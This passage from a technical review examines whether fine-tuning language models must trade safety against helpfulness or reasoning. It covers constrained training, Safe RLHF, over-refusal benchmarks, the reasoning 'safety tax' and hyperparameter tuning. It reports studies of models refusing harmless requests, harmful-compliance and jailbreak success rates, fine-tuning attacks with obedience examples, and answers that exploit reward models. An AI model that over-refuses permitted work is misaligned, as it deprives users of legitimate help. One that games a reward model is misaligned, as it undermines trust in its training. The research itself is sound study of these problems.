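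Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, object that chance constraints count a slight failure and a disastrous one equally. They instead set a separate limit for each example, with its own multiplier, and can relax the limits for difficult examples, with a penalty that grows with the size of the exception. (The ramp used by Entesari and Fazlyab partly answers the objection, because it gives larger rises more weight.) In their safety experiment, Hounie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that was helpful but unsafe. With individual limits, it refused every unsafe test prompt and its helpfulness score fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average cap lowered the score by 9%. This experiment added refusals to a model that lacked them, which may be easier or harder than preserving existing ones.

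### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and starts fine-tuning at (0, 0), where it is perfectly safe. Its losses are

task loss = ½(x + y − 1)²

safety loss = ½ · 100 · y²

Any weights x and y that add up to 1 solve the task. Changing x doesn't affect safety, but changing y damages it a lot. The safety loss has a *curvature* (the rate at which its slope changes) of 100 in the y direction and 0 in the x direction. The task loss and the safety loss are both zero at (1, 0).

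| How the trainer chooses the weights | Final weights | Task loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the task loss | (½, ½) | 0 | 12.5 |
| The same with a smaller learning rate | (½, ½) | 0 | 12.5 |
| The solution nearest to the start | (½, ½) | 0 | 12.5 |
| Gradient descent on y alone | (0, 1) | 0 | 50 |
| Gradient descent on x alone | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Task loss plus any positive multiple of the safety loss | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

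Gradient descent misses the safe solution because the task loss always has the same slope in x as in y. Every step changes the two weights equally, so they move along a diagonal line to (½, ½). A smaller learning rate only shortens the steps along that line. AdamW's separate scaling for each weight doesn't help either, because the slopes for both weights have been the same at every step.

A smaller learning rate can still look safer if training stops early. After ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the safety loss is about 10 and the task loss is nearly zero. After ten steps at 0.01, the safety loss is 0.4, but the task loss has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.33. The second model is safer because it has learned less, so a fair test of learning rates would compare models that do equally well on the task.

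Staying close to the original weights doesn't help in this example. The unsafe solution is 0.71 away from the start and the safe one is 1 away. A distance limit below 0.71 prevents the model from solving the task, and a limit of exactly 0.71 allows only the unsafe solution. A better distance measure would count movement in y much more than movement in x. A KL limit on safety prompts does roughly this for small changes. The divergence then depends on the *Fisher information*, which measures how quickly the model's output distribution changes as the weights move in each direction.

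The penalty works for any positive λ because the combined loss is zero at (1, 0) and positive everywhere else. The size of λ affects only how long training takes. With a tiny λ, the weights first go almost to (½, ½) and then move slowly along the line of solutions towards (1, 0).

The same thing can happen with many weights. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies linear models that learn one task after another and have more weights than they need for each. Gradient descent on a new task ends at the solution nearest to where it started, and that solution can do worse on the old task even when some setting of the weights solves both. The model forgets nothing if the two tasks depend on the same directions in the space of weights, or on directions at right angles. After one pass through the tasks, forgetting is worst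 at intermediate angles. The directions in the two-weight example are 45 degrees apart, the worst angle in that analysis.

The two-weight example may therefore overstate how much a network with billions of weights forgets. Goldfarb and Hand (2025), in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*, prove that in one two-task setting, a linear model with enough weights for the amount of data still does well on the first task after learning the second. Language models are not linear, so we can't infer from either result how much they forget. The two-weight example shows only that fine-tuning can lose safety even when learning the new task doesn't require it.

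### Conflict or bad selection

Fine-tuning can lose safety because every solution to the task conflicts with it, or because training picks an unsafe solution when safer ones exist. In the two-weight example, safer solutions exist. Changing the safety loss to 12.5(x + y)² removes them. Gradient descent still ends at (½, ½) with a safety loss of 12.5, but every other solution to the task now has the same safety loss. Adding a safety penalty can then only trade one loss against the other. With λ = 0.04, training stops where x + y = ½, with a task loss of 0.125 and a safety loss of about 3.1.

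Measuring a model's safety after fine-tuning does not show whether a loss of safety came from a conflict with the task or from bad selection by gradient descent, because the final weights and losses can be the same in either case. A researcher can test for bad selection by looking for a safer model that does as well on the task. If one exists, the loss of safety was at least partly due to bad selection. Failing to find one is weaker evidence of a conflict, because the search method may have been poor. The same distinction appears in the Lagrange multiplier, which is zero when the only problem is bad selection, because tightening the cap does not worsen task performance, and positive when there is a conflict.

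Kim, Kwak and colleagues claim that "poor optimization choices, rather than inherent trade-offs" often cause the loss of safety. Even if they are right that there is usually no inherent trade-off, better learning rates or batch sizes won't necessarily solve the problem. No learning rate solves it in the two-weight example. Real networks have more complicated losses, so these settings may well affect which solution training reaches, but only experiments can show how much.

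Whether there is a conflict also depends on which weights the trainer can change. If the trainer freezes x in the original two-weight example, the only solution left is (0, 1), with a safety loss of 50. Freezing y removes the danger. LoRA restricts changes to a small set of directions, so in principle it could either create a conflict or protect the model from a bad selection.

The clearest conflict arises when the task data contain an answer to a prompt and the safety data contain a refusal of the same prompt, because no model can give both responses a probability above one half. Chen and colleagues trace the conflict between capability and safety to this kind of overlap. But a dataset of harmless examples should seldom include a prompt the model ought to refuse.

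A more plausible candidate for a conflict between the goals is the loss of refusals that Wang, Hu and colleagues caused by training on harmless requests built to provoke refusals. There is no contradiction in answering those requests and refusing harmful ones, and a model nearly managed both when the harmless requests shared a surface feature, so this looks more like bad selection than conflict. But a model that recognises a surface feature may be unable to tell harmless requests from harmful ones in general. If it can't, the goals conflict in practice for that model.

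### A safety loss is only a proxy for harm

All these formulations assume that "safe" can be written as a loss, or some other score, on sampled prompts. That score is only a proxy for harm. A model may meet a constraint on the prompts used in training and break it on others, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. Trainers also seldom have the developer's original safety data, so they use substitutes. Chen and colleagues show that their guarantee for the penalty weakens as the substitute prompts and answers differ more from the originals. The usual safety loss also depends on exact wording. If a model stops saying "I can't help with that" and starts refusing just as firmly in other words, its safety loss rises although it has become no more dangerous.

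Improving the proxy can even make a model less safe. Before the main experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab trained each model further on 5,000 answers labelled as safe, which amounts to minimising the safety loss directly. The rate of harmful answers fell from 43.0% to 35.0% for Qwen 3.5 4B, but rose from 43.4% to 54.6% for Qwen 3.5 9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. They then used these retrained models as the standard for judging their method. After learning the sentiment task under the constraint, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 77.6% of prompts, so by that standard it had lost no safety, even though the rate for the model Meta released was only 55.3%.

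Measures of the finished answers can disagree as well. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored models trained on Alpaca for compliance with harmful requests and for the harmfulness of their answers. Compliance was generally more common than harmfulness, since a model can respond to a dangerous question without saying anything dangerous. For Llama 1B, harmfulness often fell over five epochs while compliance rose. Whether this counts as progress or safety erosion depends on which of the two measures the trainer limits.

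Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that future work could apply the constraint to a reward model's scores of the fine-tuned model's own answers. This would avoid the dependence on exact wording, but reward models make mistakes, and training might produce answers that exploit them.

The objection also limits what researchers can prove by searching for better solutions. In the two-weight example, (1, 0) is safe by definition. If researchers find a real model with low task loss and low safety loss, they have shown that the two losses are compatible, but the model may still help with harmful requests that their prompts did not cover.

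## Must a model refuse less to become more helpful or more capable?

A model that refuses a harmful request is less helpful to the person who made it, so helpfulness and refusal conflict to that extent. Whether a model must comply with more harmful requests to help more with harmless ones, or to get better at maths, depends on how well training can separate the requests it should refuse from all the others.

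### A price for harm

In ordinary RLHF, annotators give one overall preference between two answers. If the question is how to become a serial killer, the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one, and annotators have to decide which quality matters more. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two judgements. Annotators labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model, whose score r is higher for more helpful answers, and a cost model, whose score c is above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones. Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

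Ideally, no answer to any prompt would have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

maximise average r subject to average c ≤ τ

Here τ is the cap on harm. Like any cap on an average, it can hide serious failures on a few prompts.

RLHF also includes a penalty, with weight β, on the KL divergence from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that the best possible model then has a simple form. For a fixed multiplier λ, the aim is to make r − λc as high as possible on average, minus the KL penalty. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so r − λc − β log(π/π_ref) has the same value for every answer.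 Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to the answer. Solving for π gives

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp((r − λc)/β)

The multiplier λ acts as the price of harm, because one unit of cost cancels λ units of helpfulness.

Suppose the reference model answers a certain harmful request half the time and refuses otherwise. Answering has reward r = 1 and cost c = 1, refusing has zero for both, and β is 0.5. With no penalty for harm (λ = 0), the best model answers with probability 0.88. This probability falls to 0.5 at λ = 1 and to 0.10 at λ = 2.1. Now suppose the request is instead how to kill weeds, and answering has the same reward but no cost. The best model then answers with probability 0.88 at every λ. But if the cost model mistakenly gives the answer a cost of 0.5, the probability falls to 0.48 at λ = 2.1. In this idealised solution, a high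 λ reduces help with harmless requests only where the cost model makes mistakes.

Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the average cost never rises as λ rises, so a trainer can search for the lowest λ that keeps the average cost within the cap. If the model meets the cap without any penalty, that λ is zero. They tested this without further training, by sampling several answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and choosing the one with the highest r − λc. The calculated λ was 0.6. The average cost exceeded the cap at lower values, and higher values reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

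However, when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, changing λ made little difference to either grade. The two grades had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from the evaluation's separate reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues infer that both of GPT-4o-mini's grades reflect the general quality of an answer. If so, using such a model as a judge could hide a real trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

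Helpfulness and safety can improve together if a model starts out poor at both. Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, which had been trained to follow instructions but not specifically to refuse, through three more rounds of training. The share of harmful answers fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating (calculated from wins and losses) rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. This shows that Alpaca-7B started well short of the Pareto frontier, where a model can improve on one measure only by getting worse on the other. It doesn't show how large that trade-off would be for a model already on the frontier.

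Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights for the harm penalty, ranging from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did less well than a weight that changed during training. Not all later methods use an adjustable weight. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, and SafeDPO replaces the reinforcement learning with a form of supervised training.

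### Why the price can keep swinging

Safe RLHF finds the price by alternating between two updates, an approach known as a primal-dual method. The primal update changes the model's weights to raise r − λc at the current price. The dual update changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average c − τ))

If the model is too harmful, the penalty for harm rises and the model becomes more cautious. Once the average harm score is below the limit, the penalty starts to fall, but it may still be high enough to make the model more cautious than it needs to be. Later the penalty may fall too far, and the model becomes harmful again.

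Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the swings with a simpler problem. In its smallest version, one player changes x to raise the product xy, and the other changes y to lower it. The solution is (0, 0). With a step size of α, the updates are

x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx

The players circle the solution, and each round multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + α²), which is always more than 1. With α = 0.1, they are 64% further away after 100 rounds than when they started. Averaging over many rounds can cancel out the circling, but a developer releases the last model rather than an average.

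As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose an optimistic method, which uses the previous gradient to anticipate the next one. In their experiments, the update to the Lagrange multiplier on the safety constraint uses 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ in place of the current gradient gₜ. The multiplier therefore stops rising sooner if the model is quickly becoming safer.

They prove that the last model then approaches the best one at a geometric rate, meaning a bound on the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The proof assumes that the trainer can choose any probabilities over answers, that some model satisfies all the constraints with room to spare, that the scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every answer at least some minimum probability. For a model with adjustable weights, they prove only that training approaches a neighbourhood of the best solution. The size of this neighbourhood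 depends on errors in the updates and on the minimum probability. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so the guarantee may be weak for real language models.

In a toy problem with two possible answers and a 30% limit on one of them, the ordinary updates kept oscillating and the optimistic ones settled. Li and colleagues also trained the same Alpaca-7B model with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, and their method scored better on both helpfulness and safety. But they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The experiment therefore shows that the optimistic method tolerates large step sizes better, but it doesn't show that the method beats a well-tuned ordinary run.

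Unstable training can look like a conflict between helpfulness and safety. The model will be overcautious if a run happens to stop while the penalty on harm is too high, and harmful if the penalty is too low. A stable method would remove this source of apparent conflict, but the theorem does not show how helpful the best model within the harm limit would be.

### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

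Early evidence suggested that a model could learn to refuse without losing general ability, but might then refuse too much. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals, to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. They trained LLaMA and Falcon models, which had no earlier safety training, on these mixtures. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the answers substantially less harmful.

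Even 2,000 safety examples barely changed the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's scores on general benchmarks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 77.1%. But the same model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 prompts from XSTest, a test set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The sample is small, but the effect is large, and BoolQ could not have detected it because its questions don't sound dangerous.

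*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation based on how training on one prompt changes the answers to another. The effect is larger when the model processes the two prompts in similar ways. Throughout safety training, the model processed prompts that only seemed toxic much like truly toxic ones, so training it to refuse toxic prompts also made it more likely to refuse the others. Even for ordinary prompts, the probability of refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. This is the reverse of He and colleagues' conjecture that learning to answer harmless list questions can make a model answer harmful ones.

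Including harmless examples with helpful answers in the safety training can help keep refusals from spreading to harmless requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), using examples less similar to the features of harmful prompts that triggered refusals lowered the attack success rate (ASR), but the model also refused more harmless requests. The paper describes this trade-off as inherent in safety training. That seems too strong, because the experiment varied only one kind of data, and other changes to safety training have improved both measures.

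*STAR-S* (2026) trains reasoning models to think through a set of safety rules before they answer. With general rules in the set, a 14-billion-parameter model refused 11.6% of harmless test requests, compared with 15.9% without them. Its safety score against jailbreaks also rose slightly, from 92.9 to 93.6. That gain may be noise, but the model refused fewer harmless requests without a drop in its safety score.

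Differences between finished models point the same way. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models for over-refusal and for unsafe answers to harmful prompts. If less over-refusal always meant more harmful compliance, the two rates would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, a test set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, together with harmful prompts for comparison:

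| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen had lower rates of both unsafe answers and over-refusal than Llama and Airavata. Falcon's rate of unsafe answers was 0.16 percentage points lower than Qwen's, but its over-refusal rate was almost nine points higher. So there may still be a trade-off among the best models, although most models could apparently improve on one measure without getting worse on the other.

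The lack of correlation does not prove that any particular model avoids the trade-off. The 21 models differ in ability, training data and much else, and a weak model may do badly on both measures. Training one model repeatedly with different amounts of pressure to refuse would be more informative. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judge models' ratings agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on harmful compliance, so small differences in the right-hand column may mean little.

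Over-refusal remains common after some training methods. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that models trained with ORPO, a form of preference training that needs no reference model, refused 31.6% of the XSTest prompts the paper used. It also argues that none of the methods it tested achieved robust refusals without some practical drawback, such as longer reasoning or more over-refusal.

### Does learning to refuse make a model worse at reasoning?

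Bianchi and colleagues found no loss of general ability, but there is stronger evidence of a loss in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, a model already trained to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 safety examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, paired each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long chains of thought. The researchers measured harmful answers on BeaverTails and averaged accuracy over three maths and science tests.

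| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems "unavoidable" when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards. Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. Using SafeChain instead harmed reasoning less, but it also reduced harmful answers less.

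*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) states in its definition of the safety tax that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance".

Another result in *Safety Tax* doesn't look like a trade-off, because the model lost capability without becoming safer. When Huang and colleagues trained a different model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its accuracy on science questions fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

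Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute much of the loss to the style of the safety data. These data usually come from another model or from human writers, so training on them also teaches the model to reason in an unfamiliar way. Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite the examples in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten versions. They used a 7-billion-parameter model with an average reasoning accuracy of 57.8% and a safety score of 38.3%.

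| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original wording | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

For R1-ACT, rewriting the data recovered 21 points of reasoning accuracy with no loss of safety, so that part of the tax was avoidable. This fits the finding by Fraser and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on its own answers weakens its refusals much less than fine-tuning it on someone else's. In both cases, unfamiliar data seem to disrupt abilities that the training did not need to change. But even the best result in the table is nine points below the original 57.8%. Something else in the data or the training must account for the remaining gap, and it could still be a real conflict between safety and reasoning.

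In November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reported removing the tax altogether. At each step, their method compares g_s, the gradient of the safety loss, with g_r, the gradient of the reasoning loss. For a small learning rate η, the reasoning performance lost by including safety in that step is about

−η × (g_s · g_r)

When the two gradients conflict, their dot product g_s · g_r is negative, and the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient g_s. For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 1), it replaces g_s with (0, 1). When the gradients don't conflict, it leaves g_s unchanged.

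Sun and colleagues report that models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters became safer and over-refused less, without losing general reasoning ability. Their training also includes maths and coding problems, which could either prevent a loss of reasoning ability or make up for one. The formula ignores effects proportional to η², which can accumulate over many steps. It also protects only the skills that the reasoning examples cover.

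Conflicting gradients are also weaker evidence of conflicting goals than they may seem. They show only that one small step can't follow both gradients fully. In the two-weight example, the gradients conflict throughout ordinary gradient descent, even though the weights (1, 0) satisfy both goals perfectly.

### Is the trade-off in later fine-tuning fundamental?

In downstream fine-tuning, the model has already learned to refuse, and the question is whether it must refuse less to learn a new task. Chen and colleagues start from the observation that fine-tuning for capability "inevitably compromises safety", and say their theorems describe the "fundamental limits" of the trade-off.

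The theorems concern two quantities. The *task gap* is the difference between the fine-tuned model's task loss and the lowest loss possible on the task data. The *safety gap* is the same difference for the original safety data. Two of the theorems cover fine-tuning with a safety penalty of weight λ:

safety gap ≤ constant/λ + terms for the mismatch between substitute and original safety data

task gap ≤ λ × Σ D(x) × KL(safety answers to x ‖ task answers to x)

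The sum covers only prompts x that appear in both the safety data and the task data, and D(x) is the fraction of the safety data with prompt x. A heavier penalty tightens the limit on the safety gap and loosens the limit on the task gap.

The other two theorems cover fine-tuning within a distance r of the original weights. One is the limit already described on how far the safety loss can rise. The other is

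task gap ≤ original task gap − ‖g‖²/(2M)

Here g is the gradient of the task loss at the start, and M is an upper bound on the loss's curvature nearby. The bound on the task gap comes from comparing the best model within the distance limit with the result of one well-chosen gradient step.

All four results are upper bounds, so they limit how large the gaps can be but don't rule out both gaps being small. To show that a trade-off is unavoidable, Chen and colleagues would need a lower bound proving that the safety gap must exceed some amount whenever the task gap is small.

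When the safety and task datasets have no prompts in common, the theorems suggest that a model doesn't have to give up safety to learn the task. The sum in the bound on the task gap is then empty, so the bound is zero. Since the gap can't be negative, it must also be zero, and the model learns the task fully however heavy the penalty. If the trainer also has the original safety data, a large enough λ makes the safety gap arbitrarily small, so the model loses almost no safety.

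The proof of this compares the trained model with a hypothetical one that answers every task prompt as in the task data and every remaining safety prompt as in the safety data. It makes the generous assumption that some setting of the weights produces this hypothetical model and that training finds the best solution. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, and LoRA restricts how training can change them, so learning one answer may interfere with another even when the prompts differ. The theorem neither proves nor rules out such interference.

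The final bound, on the task gap under a distance limit r, also needs a condition that its statement omits. The well-chosen step has length ‖g‖/M, which must be at most r, or the bound can fail. In the two-weight example, the formula implies that the model can solve the task within an arbitrarily small distance, but the nearest solution is 0.71 away.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B, with general instructions from the Orca collection standing in for safety data. They trained the base model on Orca, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on other datasets, using penalties with λ between 0.1 and 0.9. Across these penalties, a lower task loss came with a higher loss on Orca. The task gap was smallest for a dataset of code edits, whose prompts have little in common with Orca's, and larger for Alpaca, whose general instructions resemble Orca's.

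The choice of substitute data affected the results as the theory predicts. The penalty preserved the earlier training best when it used Orca itself, less well with Alpaca's prompts answered by GPT-4, and least well with the same prompts answered by an older OpenAI model.

Since Orca is not a set of refusals, the conflict here may be only one of style. Alpaca and Orca often contain answers to similar questions by different models, and learning to imitate one set of answers makes a model worse at predicting the other, which would not make the model more dangerous.

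The theorem also may not explain the measured gaps. The sum covers only identical prompts, and two large instruction collections probably share few of them. The gaps may instead come from interference between similar prompts, the limits of LoRA or incomplete training. Any of these could affect refusals too, but each would need a different remedy.

### When one prompt has two incompatible answers

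A conflict is unavoidable if the task data always answer a prompt that the safety data always refuse. Let p be the probability that the fine-tuned model answers it. With a safety penalty of weight λ, training minimises

−log p − λ log(1 − p)

The first term falls as p rises, and the second rises. They balance where 1/p = λ/(1 − p), which gives

p = 1/(1 + λ)

| Penalty λ | Probability of answering | Task loss | Safety loss |
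|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

No learning rate, optimiser or larger network can improve both losses at once here. A heavy penalty doesn't make the prompt safe either, because at λ = 9 the model still answers one time in ten. Someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

The bound on the task gap is uninformative here because refusal has probability zero in the task data, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The actual task gap is only log(1 + λ).

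A real conflict over one prompt can have little effect on average task loss. If the prompt makes up 1% of both datasets and the model can learn everything else perfectly, the probability of answering it is still 1/(1 + λ), but the average task loss rises by only 0.007 at λ = 1 and 0.023 at λ = 9. A large drop in performance on an ordinary maths dataset would therefore need another explanation, since maths problems are not prompts a model should refuse.

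The customer's fine-tuning data and the developer's safety data are more likely to share prompts when an honest customer works in a sensitive field. A security company might fine-tune a model to explain how a piece of malware works, while the developer's safety data contain refusals of the same request. The company and the developer then disagree about what the model should do, and improving the optimisation can't show which of them is right.

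They could avoid the contradiction by making the prompts different. If the company's examples all begin with a description of its business, a flexible enough model could answer questions that follow the description and refuse the same questions without it. Wang, Hu and colleagues similarly found that a model learned to answer requests with an obvious surface feature while still refusing most others. However, anyone who can copy the description into a prompt may get the answers too.

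## How much of the damage comes from poor training settings?

Training on datasets such as Dolly and Alpaca weakens refusals, though probably not through a direct conflict with the safety data. Kim and colleagues blame poor training settings. When they tuned the settings for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, its attack success rate after training on Dolly fell by 71%. But the rate on jailbreak prompts fell by only 15%, and two other models still complied with many harmful requests with tuned settings.

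### What tuning achieved

Kim and colleagues began with settings Qi and colleagues had used: the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 8. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of gradient accumulation steps and the number of epochs, and gave slower-learning runs more epochs to catch up. They measured safety by keyword matching on the 520 harmful requests of the AdvBench test set, and usefulness with MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that GPT-4o marks out of 10.

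| Training data | Method | MT-Bench | ASR (keywords) | Average judge score (1 is safest, 5 worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Default settings | 4.46 | 15.96% | 1.594 |
| Dolly | Tuned settings | 4.89 | 4.62% | 1.338 |
| Dolly | Moving average of weights | 4.33 | 2.70% | 1.024 |
| Alpaca | Default settings | 4.98 | 18.46% | 1.634 |
| Alpaca | Tuned settings | 4.67 | 8.08% | 1.340 |
| Alpaca | Moving average of weights | 5.38 | 3.08% | 1.052 |
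| Ten obedience examples | Default settings | 3.03 | 45.77% | 3.213 |
| Ten obedience examples | Tuned settings | 3.03 | 0.0% | 1.018 |
| Ten obedience examples | Moving average of weights | 4.62 | 0.0% | 1.000 |

Tuning the training settings worked about as well as mixing stored safety examples into the training data, which gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.81% on Dolly and 9.81% on Alpaca. So a trainer with no safety data could apparently get a similar result by choosing better settings. Gradient clipping, which shortens unusually long steps, reduced the ASR on Dolly to 9.62%, and LoRA reduced it to 3.72%.

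Tuning the training settings improved the judge model's scores less than the keyword scores. The judge gives a clean refusal a 1, and tuning reduced the average excess over 1 by 43% for Dolly and 46% for Alpaca. The keyword scores fell by 71% and 56%. The keyword list may explain part of the difference. It includes "Hello!", so an answer can count as safe because it greets the user.

### How the settings could matter

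A rough model of training separates two kinds of movement. Suppose each batch's gradient is the true gradient g plus random noise, which has a typical size of s/√B for a batch of B examples. After T steps at a learning rate of η, the weights have moved by roughly

ηTg because of the true gradient

ηs√(T/B) because of the noise

The noise term grows more slowly with T because random steps partly cancel out.

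If a trainer raises the batch size from 8 to 64 and keeps the same number of epochs, the model takes an eighth as many steps. Movement along the true gradient and random movement both shrink to an eighth, so the model may be safer only because it has learned less. If the trainer also runs eight times as many epochs, the movement along the true gradient returns to what it was, but the random movement is smaller by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Cutting the learning rate to an eighth and taking eight times as many steps has the same effect, as does gradient accumulation over eight batches. AdamW rescales the steps, so these figures are only approximate for real training.

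Random movement can damage safety even when the task doesn't require it. In the two-weight example, a random change of 0.1 in y at the start adds 0.5 to the safety loss, while the same change in x adds nothing. Better settings can reduce this kind of damage, but they can't change the true gradient, which leads to the unsafe solution (½, ½) at any reasonable learning rate. If the two-weight example is a fair guide, tuning should reduce the damage in real models but not eliminate it.

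Kim and colleagues have some evidence that refusals are unusually sensitive to random changes in a model's weights. They added gradually increasing random noise to all the weights of the Llama 2 chat model. When the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.004, the model had lost its refusals, but its usefulness was declining only slowly. They conclude that a small batch and a large learning rate can push a model out of its safety basin, the region of weights around the original model within which it still refuses. However, the noise in real gradients comes from the training examples and affects some directions more than others, so this experiment may not show how much damage gradient noise does in ordinary fine-tuning.

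### Did the tuned models learn as much?

MT-Bench is a weak check of whether the tuned models learned the new task as well as the default ones, because it tests general conversation. The Llama 2 chat model could already do that, so a model that had hardly changed might score well without having learned anything from Dolly. The loss on held-out Dolly examples would be a better measure.

MT-Bench scores also seem unstable. For the default run on Dolly, Kim and colleagues report a score of 3.88 in one table and 4.46 in others, although the ASR is 15.96% in all of them. That difference is bigger than the one between the default and tuned models (4.46 and 4.89). The scores can rule out a collapse in usefulness but can't show that two models are equally useful.

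This matters most for the ten obedience examples. Tuning the training settings cut the ASR from 45.77% to zero, but those examples teach obedience, so an ASR of zero may only mean that the model didn't learn them. With a batch size of 64, for example, an epoch on ten examples is a single step. Tuning wouldn't stop a deliberate attack, because someone who wanted an obedient model would go back to the default settings.

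There is also some evidence that the tuned models are not safer merely because they learned less. At a low learning rate, training for more epochs reduced the ASR on Dolly from 15.56% to 8.56% without lowering the MT-Bench score. At a higher rate of 0.00005, the ASR stayed high regardless of the number of epochs. This difference might explain why studies disagree about whether extra epochs help. As Fraser and colleagues point out, Qi and colleagues saw a small improvement between one and five epochs, while another group saw safety generally get worse. Differences between models and datasets could also explain it.

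### Jailbreaks and other models

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned two models with about 3 billion parameters on Dolly. They tested all three models on jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. On the harmless prompts, a higher score is better.

| Model | Method | AdvBench ASR | Jailbreak ASR | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Default settings | 15.96% | 57.50% | 80.48% |
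| Llama 2 7B | Tuned settings | 4.62% | 48.85% | 74.76% |
| Llama 2 7B | Moving average | 2.50% | 37.25% | 80.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Default settings | 63.46% | 83.10% | 88.57% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Tuned settings | 13.27% | 66.70% | 80.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Moving average | 3.08% | 70.55% | 87.62% |
| Phi-3 3B | Default settings | 49.04% | 79.95% | 82.86% |
| Phi-3 3B | Tuned settings | 18.27% | 65.65% | 77.62% |
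| Phi-3 3B | Moving average | 1.54% | 49.35% | 78.57% |

Tuning the training settings greatly reduced the AdvBench rate for Qwen and Phi, but Phi with tuned settings was still less safe than Llama 2 with default settings. The jailbreak rates fell by only 15% to 20%. The comparison leaves out the original models, so it is unclear how much of the remaining vulnerability comes from fine-tuning and whether some of these jailbreaks may have worked before it.

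All three models also did worse on harmless prompts after tuning, by five to nine percentage points. They may have become more cautious in general, which would mean that some of the safety improvement came from a change that also reduced their helpfulness. If Kim and colleagues picked the best settings by their AdvBench scores, the AdvBench results overstate the improvement somewhat, because the settings that score best in a search do so partly by luck. For Llama 2, the ASR fell less on SafetyInstruct than on AdvBench, from 8.6% to 5.0%, and rose slightly on RealToxicityPrompts, from 5.66% to 6.37%.

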